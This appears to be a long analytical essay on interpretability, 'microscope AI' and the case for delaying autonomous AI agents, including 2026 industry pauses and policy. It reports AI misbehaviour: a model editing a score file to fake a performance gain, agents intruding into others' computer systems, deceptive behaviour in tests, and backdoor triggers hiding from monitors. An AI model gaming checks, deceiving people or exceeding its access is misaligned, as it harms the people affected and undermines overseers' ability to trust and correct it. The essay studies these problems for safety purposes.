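OpenAI's researchers have tried making models that are easier to read from the start. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the project's researchers, a simple behaviour in these models can be explained with a circuit of only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. In 2022, a study of a behaviour of similar complexity in another language model found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64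 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500.

That is a big improvement, but the researchers trained new models with sparse connections instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. According to the essay, the method itself can't scale to the leading models. The hope is that fully understanding a small model would teach people how to understand a larger one.

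The most striking recent result on large models is a method called the Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns a model's activations h at some middle layer into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

J is a grid of numbers that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer. The researchers calculated it once for each layer from a thousand texts. "Norm" rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

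The lens often lists words that the model never writes. When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of the calculation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had been asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. While the model typed the false numbers, the lens listed "manipulation".

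But only a small part of the model's activity is readable. Typically about 25 of these word patterns are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random patterns would explain. The lens shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the network. When the researchers removed the strongest word patterns, the model still wrote fluently and classified text well, but it could no longer solve multi-step problems. The words seem to be something like notes for deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's work happens elsewhere.

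This matters for the linguist who wants to study the grammar a translation system has learned. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, who wrote in French. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish, which is what the linguist wants to study, didn't depend on the part of the model that the lens can read.

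The lens can also show only concepts that have a single word or word fragment of their own, so a concept new to people would appear at best as several related words. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings make no sense to them, and they don't know whether those readings are noise or something they fail to recognize. But when the model was given only a protein's raw sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. Outsiders can test the method, since Anthropic has released code for it and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

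### Perhaps no runway is long enough

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that more time would help. They think researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a kilobyte, but an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the weights. If that much compression were possible with little loss, they argue, the model itself could have been far smaller. Any short explanation will leave out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend scaling interpretability down and planning as if it won't work.

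Olah imagined translating a network into computer code that people could understand, and he accepted that the code might be as long as Linux, an operating system with millions of lines. No one person understands all of Linux, but programmers can find and read the part they need. If networks can be translated like this, people could use the translation in the same way, without anyone having to understand all of it.

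One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that reading one part of a model may not be enough, because answering even a single question with certainty requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model would change the answer. That requires an account of the whole model. This objection seems right for certifying safety, but it matters much less in science, where researchers can test a finding in the world without proving anything about the rest of the network.

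*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie's critique, agrees that a complete understanding down to each neuron is neither likely nor desirable. It suggests that people may not need one, just as engineers can tell whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel. Deception might similarly be a large-scale pattern that people could spot without tracing every small circuit. The essay offers this only as a plausible story, and gives it and its other stories less than even odds. It calls the lack of time the most important objection, and says very strange general AI will probably arrive before even messy tools for tracking deception.

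### Narrow models need less time

A network that predicts properties of knots doesn't have to represent unrelated subjects such as politics or sport, so there is less in it to interpret. If a model of protein sequences had 10 million features (an invented figure), a method that can list 30 million could already list them all, although people would still have to find out what they mean. In the knot project, mathematicians could work out which inputs mattered without any major advance in interpretability, so existing methods are already enough for networks that small.

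Narrow models also make the safety check easier. A model trained only on protein sequences has no information about its inspectors, so it could hardly set out to mislead them. If inspectors miss something, the likely result is a mistaken hypothesis about a protein, which laboratory experiments can catch.

But narrow training doesn't guarantee readable knowledge. The transformer that learned to predict planets' orbits was very narrow, and researchers who looked for Newton's law in it found a patchwork of rules. More time would not have helped them if the law wasn't there. Some scientific models are also very large. And the interesting questions about a disease may depend on genes, diet and medical records together, which gives developers a reason to return to general models.

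In a later review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie praised the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. He still doubted that microscopes would be useful, because he expected future general systems to teach people such concepts directly. If so, narrow microscopes will be useful only until then. But a general system can teach only what it can put into words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't correctly describe how it added two numbers. Until models can explain themselves reliably, tools that don't depend on their explanations will be useful.

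### Automated researchers

AI systems already do some interpretability work. They label millions of features, and Google DeepMind says that agents can now carry out some of its investigations. If agents could do most of the work, the tools' doubling time might fall sharply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment research back. They built agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

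In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to retrain models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without making the models less capable. The agents found methods that worked for all ten. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had scored 60 out of 100, for example, the agents would have raised its score to 94 and the humans to 68. The methods also worked on models more than four times as large.

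These results are impressive, but neither project was about interpretability. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so an agent could try an idea, check the score and try again. Interpretability has few such scores. An agent rewarded for convincing explanations would probably learn to produce them whether or not they were true.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives several reasons to expect errors that nobody notices. When agents work to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are worst at catching. These mistakes may not resemble human ones, and people may be unable to assess some of the arguments. Agents that share weights or training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10%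 if they always miss the same errors.

Using agents to build an alternative to agents is awkward, but less so if they work in a closed environment on small tasks whose results people can test. For example, researchers can check an agent's label for a gene feature on new DNA, but they can't easily test its report that a model contains no optimizer. If that report is wrong, people may wrongly trust both the agent and the model. Automated researchers could therefore greatly shorten the wait for discoveries, but shorten the wait for a safety certificate much less.

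### Does interpretability speed up the models too?

Better tools may also help developers build stronger models, which would use up the time the tools save. In the earlier example, models double every year, and tools that double their reach every six months catch up in about five years. If interpretability research also cut the models' doubling time to about seven months, catching up would take 15 years.

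Olah replied that the harm and the benefit are linked. He expected the outcome to depend on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error can. If they can, AI will advance faster, but developers will also come to rely on understanding their models, which he thought would help greatly with safety. If they can't, interpretability will do little to speed up AI, and people can still use it for audits.

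The weak point in this reply is that developers can take one useful finding and ignore the rest. A company might learn from interpretability how to make its model faster and still know nothing about the model's objectives. Some researchers want findings of this kind. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends looking for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models.

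The evidence so far is more reassuring than Segerie's earlier warning that successful interpretability could be harmful because it would make AI more capable. In a later review, Segerie thought he had probably been wrong, since the field hadn't significantly boosted capabilities and its methods seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. He still thought interpretability could lead to a new way of training models on much less data.

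One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how analysis can improve a model without making it more powerful. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give a principled answer whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards it behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. In a test of 100 role-played situations, its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, where 1 is the most deceptive. A more honest model is also a better product, so it may bring forward the use of agents, but this is a fairly mild version of the problem.

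### How people would know the tools are ready

Without agreed tests, a developer in a hurry could declare the tools good enough at any time. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two tests of whether an explanation is faithful. The first is to replace a model's activations with ones generated from the written explanation alone and check whether the model still works as well. The second is to disrupt everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and check whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones. The essay presents this as a good sign for the field because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

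Other tests check inspectors' findings against a known answer. Anthropic has had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. But even if inspectors find 30 planted flaws out of 30, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10% by standard statistics. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Segerie points out that if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger, a sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger won't reveal a feature for deception.

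In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a model's mistake. This is a sensible test for microscope AI, because its findings have to be useful to people outside AI research. But the test needs a source of correct answers other than the expert. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the explanation is supposed to help the doctor see that jet lag is more likely. Those symptoms after a long flight should make a doctor think of a blood clot in the lung. Under Barez's plan, the doctor's mistaken correction would permanently change the model.

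Taken together, these ideas suggest a set of milestones:

| Test | What would count as success | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild activations from written explanations | The model performs as well as before | Strictest versions score zero |
| Disrupt everything outside an explained circuit | The behaviour survives | Weaker versions work in small models built for the purpose |
| Explain a whole small language model, such as GPT-1 | People can account for any part of it | Still a goal |
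| Find hidden flaws without being told what they are | Hundreds of finds, with few misses or false alarms | A few successful exercises |
| Recover a rule that experimenters already know is in the data | A team that doesn't know the rule finds it | Works for some small networks, failed for planetary orbits |
| Help experts catch a model's mistakes | They catch more than they do with ordinary tools | Proposed |

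A laboratory using a narrow model to study one disease could start once its method passes the test with a known rule, since it will check every new finding by experiment. A developer certifying a general model would need to pass nearly all the other tests and repeat some of them on each new model. Recording how long each reading takes would also help. If the next model takes as many months to read as the last, the tools aren't catching up with the models, even if the individual findings are good.

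## Should agentic systems be delayed?

Interpretability would have more time to catch up if developers slowed down. Calls for delay cover at least three different proposals:

- A general slowdown limits how capable new models can become, whether they predict or act.
- A limit on autonomy restricts systems that act on their own, but lets developers keep training predictive models.
- In a leader's delay, a single developer that is far ahead of its rivals puts off building agents and works with microscopes in the meantime.

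A general slowdown in AI development would also delay microscope AI, because the most informative microscopes would probably be very large predictors. Limiting only autonomy would allow work on microscopes to continue and would remove their main competitor, agentic systems.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger wrote that the largest AI coalition might be able to stick with microscope AI for quite some time if interpretability tools were really good and it had a strong lead over the next largest coalition. It could use that time to work out how to align agents, or to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a position so strong that no rival could challenge it. The post also reports Olah's complaint that people in AI safety talked a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom but seemed to have simply accepted that someone has to build agents.

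### The case for waiting

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. They accept that partly autonomous systems can be worth having if people keep control of them, but they want developers not to build systems that write and run their own code without predefined limits.

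The people who caught the false alarm had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day may have neither, so the example is a much better argument for real checks than for merely requiring a person's approval.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre focuses more narrowly on the risks of systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre argues that people can control systems like these two and get most of the benefits of AI from them. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties,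 and would cap the computation for training any model at 10²⁷ operations. A microscope AI doesn't act, so it isn't the kind of system he fears, but training a very large, general one could still exceed his cap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up work on their own successors, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

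He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI.

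Both of Amodei's reasons concern agents. A predictor that people only inspect can't attack other computers or do research on its successor, so a limit on autonomy would address his worries more directly than a limit on capability in general. He instead proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access, coordinating between companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models of every kind but would spend more time making them safe.

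### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Several happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, and in Meta's case a mistake in the test setup had given the model internet access. According to Amodei, the economic damage from OpenAI's case was minimal and nobody was hurt.

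These incidents support the view that agents carry risks that predictors don't. A network without tools or a connection to other computers couldn't have entered anyone's systems, whatever it had learned. But the incidents also show that limiting the sale of agents wouldn't be enough, because a model can do harm in a test before any customer uses it. An effective limit on autonomy would have to cover training and testing as well.

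Employees added to the pressure. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that, days before the September essay, Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's statement that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the delay of at least six weeks was for security and alignment work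 and didn't result from any particular incident. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company also trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

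Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict its data and the only one that microscope AI requires. This delays Anthropic's next predictor, while the company continues to sell agents based on earlier ones.

OpenAI's plans for longer-term limits also concern prediction. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

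log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text that the model hasn't seen before, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, where the typical probability is about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

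Under his proposal, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Interpretability could provide that successor, so his proposal comes closer than any other from 2026 to making AI progress wait for interpretability. But the limit would apply equally to a microscope and an agent, because both depend on a predictor.

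The actual pauses were less closely tied to interpretability. In his September essay, Amodei listed interpretability as one of four uses for the extra time, along with alignment, testing and better-run operations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave non-agentic AI as a reason for pausing, and both publicly plan to build safer agents.

### The government's position

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and that Congress is too divided to act.

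At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a self-regulation accord that he called morally binding. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in early December he still said nobody could slow AI down.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The government has therefore responded to the summer's incidents by asking companies to supervise their agents, but has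 not asked them to build fewer or to delay them.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". It isn't clear whether this description would fit a microscope AI that predicted far better than any person but never acted.

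### Lives lost while waiting

AI could prevent many deaths, so people might die because of a delay. Amodei, who supports slowing down, feels this concern strongly. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through the trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they might have 1,400. With a probability P that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life if

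(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any P below about 97%.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas supporters of delay mostly want to build it later. A rough calculation for a delay of one year gives a very different result. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose everyone who lives until superintelligence arrives benefits equally, unless it kills them all. A year's delay then improves an average person's chances if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than

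0.75% × (1 − P)

If the risk P is 10%, the delay has to bring it down to about 9.3% to be worthwhile. A two-year delay that halved the risk to 5% would clearly be worthwhile, but a further year that lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points would not. In Bostrom's own models, the best course is often to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

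His figures depend heavily on the assumption that only people alive today matter. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss and much longer delays become reasonable. And if AI can bring medical advances without superintelligence, a delay would cause fewer deaths.

The objection is weaker against a limit on autonomy, because developers could keep training models of proteins, genes and medical records, and researchers could keep learning from them. Patients would lose whatever agents could have added by running laboratories or designing trials. The size of that loss is uncertain, but it is surely smaller than if all AI progress stopped.

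### Rivals who don't stop

A developer that waits alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then take the lead. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

In practice, companies' leads are small. Amodei puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six months to a year. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the closest American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six months to a year over a Chinese one.

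These figures weaken the case for a delay by the leading company. Hubinger's scenario requires a strong lead and really good tools, and no company has either at the end of 2026. The nine months of reading in the earlier hypothetical example would use up almost any current lead. A coalition of American companies could wait longer than a single company, but its members would have to trust one another.

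Common rules are the obvious remedy for competitive pressure, because a delay that applies to every developer doesn't change their relative positions. OpenAI cited its own costly pause in arguing for them. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company said common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination between companies to run into legal problems without government support, and the government doesn't want a slowdown.

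Amodei's main answer to competition from China has been to widen the American lead with export controls on advanced chips. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, he called this lead a "security buffer" and expected that any slowdown would be essentially impossible if both countries reached powerful AI together. By late 2026 he also supported measures against the theft of models. These policies might provide more time, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

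Hubinger's scenario makes this suspicion understandable. If a country hears that its rival may use a delay to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it has good reason to speed up. A country in the lead that wanted others to tolerate its position would have to convince them that it was using the time for safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests and that the fear of China is not such a strong objection to delay. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer matters because rivals make a pause hard to achieve but don't make it a bad idea. If Amodei would still oppose such a pause, his real reasons are the forgone benefits and his confidence that AI can be safe.

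Competition is an even bigger problem for a limit on autonomy than for a short general slowdown. A company that starts training six weeks late can keep selling its existing agents. Giving up agents would lose it customers as well as time, because their ability to act makes them more valuable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence of how investors would react if it withdrew its agents. Any limit on autonomy would therefore need to apply to all the main competitors from the start.

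### A stock of unused capability

Delay can also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold every year. Developers who train a new model each year will take two fourfold steps in two years. If they stop training for those two years while chip production continues, their next model can use 16 times as much computation as their last. People would then face the whole increase at once, without having studied the model in between.

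Better methods can build up in the same way. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. This would protect customers for a while, but the companies would still have the more powerful models, and the public might be less prepared for them. Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continue during its delay, also add to the methods that build up.

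Developers could avoid a sudden jump by raising limits in small steps. Pachocki proposes a series of limits, each with its own safety requirement, so people could study models at each level. The plan would work only if developers kept to the steps even when they had the computers and methods to skip several. Limiting the supply of chips would make this easier.

The objection is especially serious for a limit on autonomy, because developers would keep training better predictors and could quickly turn them into agents once the limit ended. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in predictive performance, despite being nearly three years apart. He concludes that almost all the progress in that period came from training after the prediction stage and from the move to models that reason step by step. There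 are doubts about the measurements, but if he is right, a predictor can have a great deal of ability that only appears after further training.

Microscope AI could make the jump less dangerous. Researchers would spend the years before the limit ended studying the predictors, and might then know what abilities and objectives to expect when developers turned these models into agents. They would find out much less about this if they studied them only to learn biology or mathematics.

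### Deciding what counts as an agent

The distinction between a predictor and an agent is much less clear in law than in theory, because anyone can turn a good text predictor into an agent with a scaffold. A scaffold is an ordinary program that works in a loop:

1. It gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, and asks for a likely next step.
2. It carries out the step the model writes, for example by running a command.
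3. It adds the result to the text and asks again.

The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so someone inspecting only the weights couldn't tell whether the model was part of an agent. A rule about autonomy therefore has to cover the whole system, including its software and permissions.

Mitchell and colleagues rank levels of autonomy by how much the model's output controls the program. At the lowest level, the output has no influence on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between branches of the program, decides which tools to use, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches almost the same conclusion, but defines "fully autonomous" AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight.

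The choice of definition makes a large difference, as a few examples show:

| System | Top level for Mitchell and colleagues | *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General predictor that people only inspect | No | No | No |
| The same predictor in a scaffold that runs any code it writes, for a goal a user has set | Yes | Not unless it forms its own objectives without oversight | Yes, if it is capable enough |
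| Trading program that picks from a fixed list of orders | No | No | No, because it is narrow |

All three definitions would allow microscopes, but each has gaps. Mitchell and colleagues' levels measure how much of a program the model controls, not how much harm it can do. A trading program with a fixed list of orders could lose billions, while a model that writes code in a properly sealed environment could do little damage. A rule about objectives would be very hard to apply because nobody can yet read a large model's objectives reliably. Aguirre's approach needs thresholds for generality and intelligence, and developers would argue about where their systems fell.

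Policing agents would also be harder than policing large training runs, which need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. The scaffold that turns a model into an agent needs only a few hundred lines of code, so if a company has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it as an agent. A limit on autonomy would probably work well against companies that sell agents openly but badly against small groups and secret projects.

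Evaluators inside the companies could help by checking how developers use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz says the companies are doing good things here but haven't fully kept the promise, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

A general slowdown avoids the problem of defining agents but has its own measurement problems. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,450, their scores per token are 0.8 and 0.69. Only the second would be in the range where Pachocki expects major new abilities.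 Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, though not differences between test texts. Perplexity also doesn't measure the later training that produces agents, so it would be a poor basis for a limit on autonomy.

Amodei's November proposals include a rule about use that might be easier to define. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. With a 90-day wait, AI systems could help produce at most about four generations a year. The rule would delay agents only in this job, which is one of the most consequential they could do. Inspectors would still have to distinguish work on a successor from ordinary programming, though an agent may do both in much the same way.

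### Losing what agents can teach

People who delay agents also lose their help. Agents can already do some alignment research. Wen and colleagues, for example, built agents that did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. If agents were as good at interpretability research, limiting their autonomy might delay good interpretability tools.

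Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that progress there will keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining. He thinks many major pretraining advances could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right, using agents for everything would speed up safety research but still leave it further behind. It would make more sense for developers to let agents work on interpretability and other safety research but not on building stronger models. In practice, though, the two kinds of work overlap, and an agent skilled enough for one will usually be good at the other.

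Experience with agents is harder to replace. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that researchers couldn't have learned much about aligning capable agents before such agents existed. A limit on autonomy in 2019, when Hubinger described the microscope proposal, would have given researchers more time but hardly any relevant systems to study. In 2026 they have plenty, including examples of serious misbehaviour, so they would lose less knowledge from a delay now than they would have from one in 2019.

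Companies could also learn from agents without releasing them. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs, most of which presumably revealed nothing alarming. But a test environment protects outsiders only if it is closed, and some in 2026 were not. Research on agents during a delay would need much better containment than the companies had that summer. It would also miss problems that arise only when millions of people use a system for purposes its developers never considered.

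How much this objection matters to microscope AI depends on what people want to learn from a model. A biologist studying a model of protein sequences doesn't need experience with agents. But researchers who want to use microscope AI to learn how agents develop bad objectives need agents to study, at least in a closed laboratory, to check whether what they have learned is true.
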